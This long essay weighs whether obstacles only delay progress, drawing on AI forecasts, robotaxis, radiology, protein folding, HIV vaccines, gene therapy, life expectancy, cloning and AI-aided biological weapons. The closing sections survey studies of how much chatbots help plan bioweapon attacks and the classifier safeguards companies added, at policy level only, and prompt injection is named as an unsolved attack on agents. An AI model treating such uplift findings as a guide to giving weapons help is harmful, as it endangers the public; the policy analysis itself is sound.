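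Waymo built a working robotaxi service largely by spending billions of dollars on sensors, detailed maps and years of testing in one city after another. By 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Heavy spending wasn't enough for General Motors, which put more than $10 billion into robotaxis through its subsidiary Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the next year.

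In November 2016, Hinton, whose work had helped to revive neural networks, told a Toronto audience that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Those ten years ended last month. The American regulator has cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, but hospitals still compete for radiologists, and American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, one of the country's leading hospitals, employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

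Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if he is right about images, his advice to stop training radiologists depended on AI being able to do their whole job. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to do, and take legal responsibility for the result.

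### Forecasts made in advance

Cases like these are a poor sample because people remember the obstacles that fell dramatically or made a famous forecaster look foolish, and forget the rest. Tests such as ARC-AGI are biased in another way, because their designers choose tasks that current models fail, ordinary people can do and a computer can mark. A list of tasks fixed before anyone knew the outcomes gives a fairer picture.

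Grace, Stewart and colleagues report such a list in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they asked 2,778 AI researchers when various tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Each of the 39 tasks received about 250 estimates. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 15 percent of the people the survey could reach responded.

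The preprint states an expected date for nine tasks, meaning the date by which the combined forecast gave at least an even chance. Three were due by 2028 and six more than ten years after the survey. This is how they stand in December 2026:

- Building a website that takes payments, from scratch and without further human help (due by 2028), is done, and so is fine-tuning an open language model (by 2028).
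- Producing a new song that experienced listeners can't tell from a particular artist's work (by 2028) is probably done, though that is a stricter test than fooling casual listeners.
- Replicating a machine learning paper (2035) and working out the equations that govern a virtual world (2035) are probably feasible. Agents now run machine learning experiments routinely, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games and wrote them down in a notation of its own.
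- Carrying out a machine learning study and writing it up well enough for a leading conference (2042) is probably feasible. In 2025 a paper that an AI system had written passed peer review for a workshop at such a conference, which is a lower bar.
- Routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and choosing the theorems too (2045), is disputed. The author of Planned Obsolescence first decided that AI had got a paper into a top journal and then found the case more ambiguous.
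- Solving a famous open problem without further human input (2050) is disputed only because of the last condition. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, guiding the approach until, by his own account, Claude far outpaced him near the end.
- Installing the electrical wiring in a new house (2040) is not done, and isn't due.

On a strict count, two of the nine forecasts were too slow and none was too fast. On a generous count, eight were too slow, five of them by nine to 24 years.

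The forecasts give each task an even chance of being achieved by some date, so a few could be achieved early. If each of the six distant tasks had the same chance of being achieved each year, set to give even odds by its forecast date, the chance of success by now would range from 8 percent for the famous open problem to 16 percent for the two tasks forecast for 2035. On average, fewer than one of the six would have been achieved by now, but three to five have been. These surprises weren't independent, since progress in reasoning and programming probably explains all of them, so they are closer to one large error than to five.

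We can't tell from the nine whether researchers are also too optimistic, because none had a stated date before 2028, but we can check older forecasts. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the first round of the survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. Levermore (2023) scored its forecasts and found that the experts had expected AI to reach nine milestones by early 2023 and that it had reached ten. The total was close, but AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics.

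Experts became more pessimistic about much of the list. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016. The expected dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants had also moved later, while the date for AI researchers had moved earlier.

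The peer-reviewed version ranks all 39 tasks by when the experts expected AI to do them, which gives rough dates for the other 30. Finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software came last among the tasks expected within ten years, which puts it around 2033. AI systems did it in a US government contest in August 2025. The experts expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2028 or later, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the top human score on a past paper in 2025. But they expected AI to beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen by 2028, and nobody has shown that yet. Robots can fold laundry, but matching a shop employee's speed is harder. Several other tasks are difficult to score because nobody has tried them under the stated conditions.

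Forecasters who follow AI closely have also sometimes expected progress too soon. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* examines a forecast that models would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score was 74.5 percent, up from 72.

All these dates depend on how the question was worded. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that researchers gave much later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability. For AI that beats people at every task, the expected wait was 34 years with the first wording and 17 with the second, and Grace and colleagues combined them into 24. But the wording can't explain the errors about research and mathematics. If the second wording shortened those waits in the same proportion,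 the researchers would still have expected an AI-written machine learning paper in about 2037 and the solution of a famous open problem in about 2042.

### What separates the obstacles that fell from those that lasted

Three features seem to affect which obstacles last: whether a computer or a person can easily check success, whether an adversary adapts to each solution, and whether people can tolerate rare failures.

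| Obstacle or forecast | How long it lasted | How it ended | Success cheap to check? | Adversary adapts? | Rare failures tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of perceptrons | 17 years | Worked around | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shortage of training text | 4 years since the forecast | Worked around so far | Partly | No | Yes |
| Flattening of METR's curve | Missed by the next model | Partly outspent, partly solved | Yes | No | Yes |
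| ARC-AGI-2 | 18 months | Solved | Yes | No | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 5 months | Solved with the Provider Adapter, partly with the Standard setup | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misleading images | 13 years so far | Still standing | No | Yes | Often not |
| Prompt injection | 4 years so far | Still standing | No | Yes | Often not |
| Invented facts | 3 years since the promises | Still standing, but smaller | Often not | No | Depends on the use |
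| Driverless cars | 8 years to a first public service | Outspent in some cities | No | No | No |
| Replacing radiologists | 10 years so far | Still standing | No | No | No |

The pattern is striking, but it is easy to find a pattern in ten cases when you already know how they ended. The obstacles that lasted also tend to have more than one of the unfavourable features, so the table can't show which feature matters most.

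The survey gives some independent support for the first feature. The tasks that AI could do long before their forecast dates involve proofs, programs and machine learning experiments, where a computer can check most of the work. When success is easy to check, developers can run millions of attempts, train on the ones that worked, and quickly find out which ideas are useless. Games are the main exception. A computer can easily score them, but AI progressed more slowly at games than the experts had expected in 2016. Easy checking speeds up progress only when developers are working on the task, and the likely explanation is that the leading laboratories stopped working on games when they turned to language models.

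An adversary makes it much harder to check that a defence works. Even a thousand failed attacks don't prove it, since the next attacker may try something new. Attackers can also keep trying. If a defence stops 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike a puzzle or a shortage of text, attackers adapt as defences improve. The chance of solving such an obstacle in any given year may therefore stay low, however many researchers work on it.

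### What rare failures cost in time

Driving requires much higher reliability than a benchmark does. A model that solves 95.8 percent of ARC-AGI-2 has nearly finished the test, but a car that crashed on 4.2 percent of its trips would be useless. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each death on the road. If a driverless car had a death rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death would be exp(−λm), the same formula as for the survival of an obstacle. To be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, a developer needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent at the human death rate. In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that this takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

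METR's formula gives an idea of how much delay a demand for reliability adds in software. As Ge and colleagues set it out, a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model has a 16-hour horizon and completes tasks a fifth as long 80 percent of the time. That makes β about 0.86. The model would then succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of less than five minutes, and 99.9 percent of the time on tasks of about 19 seconds.

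| Success rate required | Longest task, with a 16-hour horizon | Extra wait until it reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | 4.6 minutes | 2.8 years |
| 99.9% | 19 seconds | 4.1 years |

The last column assumes that horizons keep doubling every 131 days and that β stays the same. The figures are rough, because few of METR's tasks can distinguish 99 percent reliability from 99.9, and a formula that fits the middle of the range may be wrong at the high end. If they are roughly right, a demand for high reliability delays AI by a few years rather than blocking it. Driverless cars took longer, probably because developers had to collect examples of failures on real roads, which was slow and put other people at some risk.

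Jobs take longer to automate than tasks for a related reason. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave an even chance that AI would beat people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds for the automation of every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising, since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, and suspected that the wording of the questions caused much of it. Radiology suggests that some of the gap may be real. A hospital that replaces a radiologist with an AI that reads ordinary scans well still needs someone to handle the unusual cases and answer for the mistakes.

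Some lasting obstacles have not held AI back. Companies put image classifiers into use even though misleading pictures could fool them, and they now sell agents that are vulnerable to prompt injection and chatbots that invent facts. Driverless cars had to wait for reliability because regulators and the public insisted on it. Where nobody insists on fixing a weakness, it can last for decades without delaying powerful AI.

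## What happened to barriers in biology that were called temporary or final?

Few obstacles to AI are old enough to show how a forecast holds up over several decades, but biology has older ones. Experts expected some of them to be overcome within a few years, and in one case said a limit would never be passed. The five cases below are too famous to be a fair sample, but their histories are long enough to show what delayed progress on each.

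### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. The order of the amino acids fixes the shape, so biologists have long hoped to compute the shape from the order. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, trace the early optimism to the chemist Linus Pauling, whose models of regular protein structures suggested that geometry might explain the rest, as it had for DNA. Then the first detailed pictures of whole proteins showed that they were surprisingly irregular. Computing the shape from physics alone also proved too hard, because simulating so many atoms took too much computing and nobody could model the forces accurately enough.

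By the early 1990s several groups were reporting rapid progress in predicting protein shapes, but some of them may have already known the shapes they claimed to predict. In 1994 John Moult and others therefore started CASP, a blind contest held every two years. Its main score is the average of the percentages of a protein's amino acids that a model places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. A score of 20 is close to random, 50 means that the overall shape is right, and a model that scores above 95 is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

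Scores in the protein structure prediction contest rose until 2002 and then hardly moved until 2016, and some people in the field wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. Counting from about 1970, the problem was 46 years old in 2016, so the Lindy rule would have given it an 8 percent chance of being solved within four years. In 2020 AlphaFold2, an AI system from DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its typical error was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. One of the contest's assessors remarked that the team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues checked AlphaFold2 on a protein whose structure they had failed to work out from their own measurements for almost a decade, and they solved it readily by starting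 from AlphaFold2's model.

Researchers had made some progress that the flat scores didn't show. According to *Starting at Go*, they had begun to give up on pure physics by about 2010 and turned to a statistical workaround. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so comparing related proteins from many species shows which parts are in contact. Better statistics made these contact maps much more reliable from about 2010, and deep learning improved them again in 2017. In the 2018 contest, the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. People who followed the contact maps had a few years' warning of this rise, despite fourteen years of flat contest scores.

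AlphaFold2 also needed data. It learned from the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, which experimenters had determined, often spending months or years on each. Someone in 1990 could have correctly forecast that computers would eventually predict protein structures, but if laboratories had stopped measuring structures because of that forecast, AlphaFold2 would not have had the data it needed.

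How much of the structure prediction problem remains depends on how one defines it. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) argues that predictions for single proteins are mostly as close to experiment as experimental error allows. Groups of proteins that bind together are harder to predict, though predictions improved enormously in 2022. For RNA, deep learning still does no better than older methods, probably because it has far fewer known structures to learn from. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) adds that the effects of mutations also remain difficult to predict.

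The organisers of the CASP contest saw signs of a plateau in 2024. Its *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) calls antibodies bound to their targets a major failure area for current methods and gives them their own category. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a Chinese team came first in that category and others with a system that runs several prediction programs and picks the best result. A ranking doesn't show how accurate the winner was, so it is too early to say whether this part of the problem is close to being solved.

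By 2024 AlphaFold's public database held over 214 million predicted protein structures, but AI-designed drugs had failed in clinical trials, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Many people had hoped that solving protein structures would quickly lead to new drugs, but a drug has to be safe and effective in people, and knowing the shape of its target is only one step towards that.

### A vaccine against HIV

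In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. People often remember her as promising more. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, for example, says she declared that a vaccine would be found within two years. The first human trial of a vaccine began in 1987, according to *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*, so her forecast for testing was only about a year off. The bigger mistake was to assume that an effective vaccine would soon follow.

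Vaccines against most viruses imitate natural infection. People who recover from measles are immune to it, so a vaccine only has to produce the same immunity without the disease. *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* explains that this approach fails with HIV because the immune response to infection neither clears the virus nor reliably prevents a second infection. An HIV vaccine therefore has to produce immunity that, in the article's words, "nature has not learned to produce". HIV also inserts itself permanently into human DNA, so a weakened live virus is too dangerous to use as a vaccine, and it mutates so fast that antibodies against one strain often don't work against another.

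Developers turned to vaccines made from pieces of HIV's outer coat, an approach that had just worked for hepatitis B. The first two large trials, which ended in 2003, found no protection. *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research* attributes this to antibodies that mostly failed to neutralise the virus and recognised only particular strains. In 2007 researchers stopped a trial of a different type of vaccine, and later analysis suggested it had made some men more likely to become infected.

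The only encouraging result for an HIV vaccine came from a trial in Thailand. *Preventive HIV Vaccines* reports that the trial had 16,402 participants and that efficacy fell from 60 percent after the first year to 31.2 percent after 42 months. The 42-month figure is based on only 51 infections in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group. When researchers tested an adapted version in South Africa, they counted 138 infections in the vaccine group and 133 in the placebo group. Two more large trials, which ended in 2021 and 2023, also found no significant protection, and no regulator has yet licensed an HIV vaccine.

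Protection against HIV came from drugs instead of a vaccine. In 2012 the US regulator approved a daily pill that prevents infection in people who take it consistently. In trial results reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young African women who received lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, caught HIV. The US regulator approved it for prevention in June 2025. Few vaccines protect people that well. But a vaccine might protect people for many years after a few doses, while these drugs work only as long as people keep taking them and somebody keeps paying for them. About 1.3 million people still caught HIV in 2024.

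Whether the HIV case was "only a delay" depends on the outcome. Drugs that could protect an uninfected person arrived 28 years after Heckler's announcement. There is still no vaccine after 42 years, and under the Lindy rule the chance of one arriving in the next ten is 19 percent. A trial of one laboratory-made antibody found that it prevented infection by the minority of strains that were sensitive to it. This suggests that a vaccine is possible but researchers don't yet have a method for making one, though it doesn't show when one might arrive.

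The case also shows that even if an obstacle only causes a delay, the delay can do great harm. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people, most of them after 1986, when the vaccine was supposed to be ready for testing. Anyone who put off other ways of preventing infection because they expected a vaccine made a terrible mistake, and it would have been a mistake even if the vaccine had eventually come.

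### Gene therapy

Many inherited diseases result from a single faulty gene, and the idea of treating them by supplying a working copy dates from at least 1972. In 1990 doctors treated Ashanti De Silva this way, a four-year-old whose immune system lacked a necessary enzyme. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* reports that when the first trials began, people expected gene therapy to become a treatment for single-gene diseases in less than a decade.

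Gene therapy was a sound idea, but the early methods of delivering genes were unsafe. Doctors usually carry the new gene into cells with a modified virus, called a vector. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disease, died four days after receiving one, because it set off a massive immune reaction. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests. Then several children in trials for a severe immune disorder developed leukaemia, because the vector had inserted the new gene next to a gene that can cause cancer and switched that gene on.

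In January 2003 the US regulator halted trials that used this type of vector in blood stem cells, and it eased the ban that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. Gene therapy took much longer to recover. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, although China had licensed one for cancer in 2003. The US first approved one for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in 2017. Treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, haemophilia and sickle cell disease have followed.

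If people expected treatments by about 1999, gene therapy was thirteen years late in Europe and eighteen in the United States. Gelsinger's death does not explain all of this delay, since *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* judged in 2009 that there had been little progress since 1990, nine years before he died. The treatment for blindness gives a rough way to separate the causes. Researchers reported restoring sight to dogs in 2001, and the human trials began in 2007. Even if caution explained that whole gap, it would account for only six of the eighteen years. The rest went to finding vectors that worked and running the trials.

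According to *Small populations, big impact*, the aftermath of Gelsinger's death brought closer oversight, stricter trials and more attention to immune reactions to vectors. In that time, laboratories also redesigned the vectors that had caused leukaemia so that they were less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. Doctors learned to follow patients for much longer, since one child developed leukaemia about fifteen years after the first cases. If companies had treated thousands of patients in 2000 with the vectors they had then, many more people would probably have died, so an earlier arrival would have been a different and worse outcome.

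Approved gene therapies still had problems. In 2025 two teenage boys with muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving one. Approval doesn't guarantee use. The gene therapy that Europe approved in 2012 cost about a million euros, and its maker let the licence lapse in 2017 after selling it for a single patient.

### Limits on life expectancy

Experts have repeatedly announced final limits to life expectancy that proved too low. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) compared such limits with the highest national life expectancy in each year. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that the average life could never exceed 64.75 years without radical innovations. He didn't know that non-Māori women in New Zealand had already passed that figure in 1921. In 1990 Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that people aged 50 could not expect more than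 another 35 years unless scientists learned to slow ageing. Japanese women exceeded that in 1996 without any such advance. On average, the limits that were exceeded lasted five years after publication.

Record life expectancy had risen in almost a straight line since 1840, from about 45 years for Swedish women to almost 85 for Japanese women, a gain of 0.243 years, or nearly three months, per calendar year. Oeppen and Vaupel suggested that if the trend continued, the record would reach 100 in about six decades. They also wrote that if life expectancy were near a maximum, the rise in the record should be slowing, but the rise was not slowing.

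Record life expectancy has risen more slowly since then. On the old trend, the record would now be nearly 91. News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women* gives 87.33 for Japanese women in 2025, still the highest of any country. Covid explains only part of the shortfall. In 2020, before the pandemic had done much harm in Japan, the figure was 87.7, while the trend implied 89.5. Japanese women's life expectancy has risen by roughly 0.1 years per year since the article appeared. At that pace, it would reach 100 around 2150 instead of in the early 2060s.

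Others have found the same slowdown with different methods. A study by Olshansky and colleagues, discussed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), examined the countries where people live longest from 1990 to 2019 and concluded that large further gains this century are unlikely. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) grouped people by year of birth. For those born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the paper's six forecasting methods give a rise of only 0.22 to 0.29 years. Some of these methods had been too pessimistic about earlier generations, but by too little to explain the whole drop.

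More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains among children under five. When 150 children in a thousand died before that age, saving all of them would have added about nine years to the average life, if the survivors lived to 60. When only two in a thousand die, saving both adds about two months. Medicine can't repeat the earlier gain, because child mortality can't fall below zero. Further progress has to come from keeping old people alive for longer, which is harder.

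Slower gains in life expectancy do not prove that there is a ceiling. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of Western Europe and found that yearly gains had roughly halved since the 1990s, but that the regions with the highest life expectancy kept improving at a fairly steady rate. They take this as a sign that longer lives are still possible. However, the rate for women in the leading region was about 49 days a year, little more than half the pace of the old trend.

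As this case shows, a run of broken limits is weak evidence that no limit exists. If the true ceiling were 95, every proposed limit below the present record of 87 would still have been broken. The broken limits therefore rule out a ceiling below the record and show that the experts who proposed them were overconfident, but they can't distinguish a ceiling of 95 from no ceiling. The pace of progress is better evidence, though even a slowdown may only mean that one method has stopped producing gains. Alexander's examples of people who expected AI trends to flatten too early have the same weakness. They are a good reason to distrust the next person who announces a plateau, but they are weak evidence that there will never be one.

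### Cloning people

Dolly the sheep, cloned from an adult cell, was born in July 1996 and announced the following February. *Qur'anic Views on Human Cloning (I)* attributes her fame to the impression that human cloning would soon follow. In January 2001 two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos, announced that they would try to produce a cloned baby within about two years. In December 2002 a company with links to a religious sect announced that one had been born, but it never allowed anyone to test the child. Almost thirty years after Dolly, there is still no confirmed human clone.

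Governments moved quickly against human cloning. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* recounts that President Clinton called it "morally unacceptable", and that Britain's fertility regulator soon declared that the technique needed a licence and that it would not issue one for treatment. Britain passed a specific ban in 2001. But gaps in other countries' laws meant that a determined group could have found somewhere to try. *Variations and voids*, a survey of the law as of 2004, found countries whose older statutes might not cover the new technique, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby.

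Meanwhile the technical barrier to cloning people weakened. In 2013 American researchers made cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them. Companies now clone pet dogs for about $50,000. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. That is much better than Dolly's one lamb from 277 attempts, but it would still be a very poor success rate for human pregnancies. Cloning a person is probably possible but would be dangerous for the mother and child.

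Lack of demand is harder to measure, but it probably matters a lot. *The global governance of human cloning* notes that supporters have presented cloning as a new way to treat infertility, but most infertile couples have other options, including IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Doctors who want stem cells can make them from adult skin without cloning an embryo. Hardly anyone needs a cloned child enough to accept the risk, and a scientist who produced one would probably be disgraced. Chalmers calls this kind of obstacle a motivational defeater, and the speed record of the SR-71 is another example.

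The ban on editing the genes of human embryos did not hold. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists opposed this, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Editing an embryo was cheap and fairly easy by then, and because it offered at least a medical excuse, people had much more reason to break the rules than they do with cloning.

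### What the five cases have in common

| Barrier | What people expected | What held things up | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shapes | A solution from geometry, then years of doubt | Physics too hard to compute, too little data | Solved for most single proteins after about 50 years |
| HIV vaccine | One ready to test by 1986 | No natural immunity to copy, a virus that mutates | No vaccine after 42 years, but preventive drugs since 2012 |
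| Gene therapy | Treatments by about 1999 | Unsafe vectors | Approved treatments since 2012 in Europe, 2017 in the US |
| Life expectancy | No average above 64.75 years | Most early deaths already prevented | 87.33 for Japanese women, rising more slowly |
| Human cloning | A cloned baby within a few years of Dolly | Law, danger, little demand | No confirmed clone after almost 30 years |

Protein prediction and gene therapy support the prediction step of the only-delays argument. In both cases, the sceptics were right about the obstacle but wrong if they thought it would last forever. Neither case supports the practical step, because what people did during the delay mattered very much. Researchers spent the long wait for protein prediction producing the data that made it possible, and they used the delay in gene therapy to make the treatments safer.

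The HIV vaccine counts against the usual short form of the argument that an obstacle only delays progress, because many people in 1984 expected a working vaccine quickly, and 42 years later there is still none. It supports a weaker version in which people find a workaround. Cloning counts against the common belief that if something can be done, somebody will do it. The life expectancy record should make people on both sides more careful, since the experts who announced limits were wrong, and the linear rise that refuted them later slowed.

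The features that seemed to separate lasting obstacles to AI from temporary ones fit these cases fairly well. Protein prediction had a public score and no adversary, and a wrong prediction harmed no one. That barrier fell within a few years once the right method appeared. HIV behaves like an adversary because it mutates to escape immune responses, and each vaccine test takes years. Gene therapy had no such adversary, but a rare failure could kill a patient. Because this comparison was made in hindsight, the fit is only modest support for the pattern.

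### How far this carries over to AI

Experiments are much faster in AI than in biology, which can greatly shorten a delay. Researchers ran about ten large HIV vaccine trials between 1998 and 2023. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, it would take about 13.5 trials to reach an even chance of at least one success (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5). At ten trials every 25 years, that would take about 34 years. An AI laboratory that tested one idea a week, each with the same 5 percent chance, would reach even odds in about three months.

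That comparison is too favourable to AI in some respects. A laboratory can test a small model in a week, but training a leading model takes months and costs far more, and some ideas work only at full size. Fast experiments also help only if the results appear quickly. No number of week-long trials could have revealed the leukaemia risk, because the disease took years to appear. AI systems may also have faults that emerge only after long use or in situations that no test includes. The biological record is therefore a better guide to how long it takes to make AI safe and reliable than to how long it takes to make it more capable.

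The other big difference between biology and AI is that AI systems are easy to copy. Every gene therapy patient needs a separately manufactured dose, which is one reason an approved treatment could end up with one customer. AlphaFold2 was an AI system, and within a few years of its success DeepMind had used it to predict about two thousand times as many protein structures as experimenters had determined in half a century. AI can go from first success to widespread use very quickly, unless the job involves robots, patients or regulators.

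Human cloning is also a poor model for AI because AI systems can be copied cheaply. A scientist who illegally cloned a baby would have produced one child and probably ended their own career. A developer who defied a ban on some kind of AI could run thousands of copies the same week and sell their work to plenty of waiting customers. People have left human cloning unused for decades, but that is weak evidence that they would do the same with a technology as profitable as AI.

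## Does lack of laboratory skill only delay the misuse of AI in biology?

People who doubt that chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon often argue that making one takes hands-on laboratory skill. The usual reply is that lack of skill only delays the danger.

Almost everyone wants the lack of laboratory skill to remain an obstacle, unlike a missing idea or a shortage of chips. Some sceptics conclude from this obstacle that safeguards aren't urgent. People who reply that it "only" delays misuse usually want safeguards sooner, and see the delay as time to build defences. They can still make the mistake of treating an obstacle that may one day disappear as if it already had.

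### Why instructions are not enough

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as the feel of doing a procedure correctly. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that past weapons programmes found it harder to build this knowledge than to acquire technology. In one Soviet case, scientists designed a weapon in Russia and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the original institute came to work beside them. Even with that help, adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments.

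Some tacit knowledge is divided among the members of a team, so it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. It is especially hard to build up in secret programmes, because avoiding detection gets in the way of learning. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore doubts that AI changes much. A novice can't tell when a chatbot's instructions are wrong, and even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment and supplies. Making a dangerous organism is also only the first stage of making a weapon.

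Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think this fails to separate easy skills from hard ones. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, but they argue that the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security.

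The Soviet case is good evidence that written instructions can fail even when trained people use them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a chatbot can also answer questions and look at photographs of what went wrong. The case's relevance to AI depends largely on whether a chatbot is more like the instructions the factory received or the scientists who came to help.

People have also predicted the end of this barrier before. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, one article described synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer, as a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces such warnings back to the 1980s, and *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* challenged them before chatbots existed. The sceptics have been right so far, but none of the earlier tools could coach its user.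 A run of false alarms is also weak evidence about the next warning, just as a run of broken limits on life expectancy was weak evidence about the next limit.

### Tests of planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early RAND test that used language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three people had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan an imaginary attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a model. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

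With so few teams, the test could have detected only a large effect. The make-up of the team seemed to matter more than the model. An extra team that knew language models well but had no background in biology got the highest score, although fewer experts marked its plan, and they marked it less strictly. Mouton and colleagues attribute the score to the team's careful reading of published research, not to the model.

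That result is a little worrying, but planning is the easier part. Mouton and colleagues also found that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering fifty years used a biological weapon, and that the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger test with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. They worked alone for up to five hours. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI found neither gain statistically significant, but Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to a correction that had changed the threshold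 for significance.

Both studies tested whether people could find and organise information. Nobody had to make anything, so the results are weak evidence about hands-on skill in either direction.

### Models that beat the experts

Models soon became much better at answering biology questions. Justen (*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of questions. On the written part of a difficult virology test, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

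Troubleshooting is supposed to require tacit knowledge, so these scores suggest that people can write down a good deal of that knowledge. But experts wrote the questions and knew which details to include, whereas a novice might leave out a crucial one.

AI companies added safeguards before anyone had shown that the models helped people in a laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent that July, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

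### Eight weeks in a laboratory

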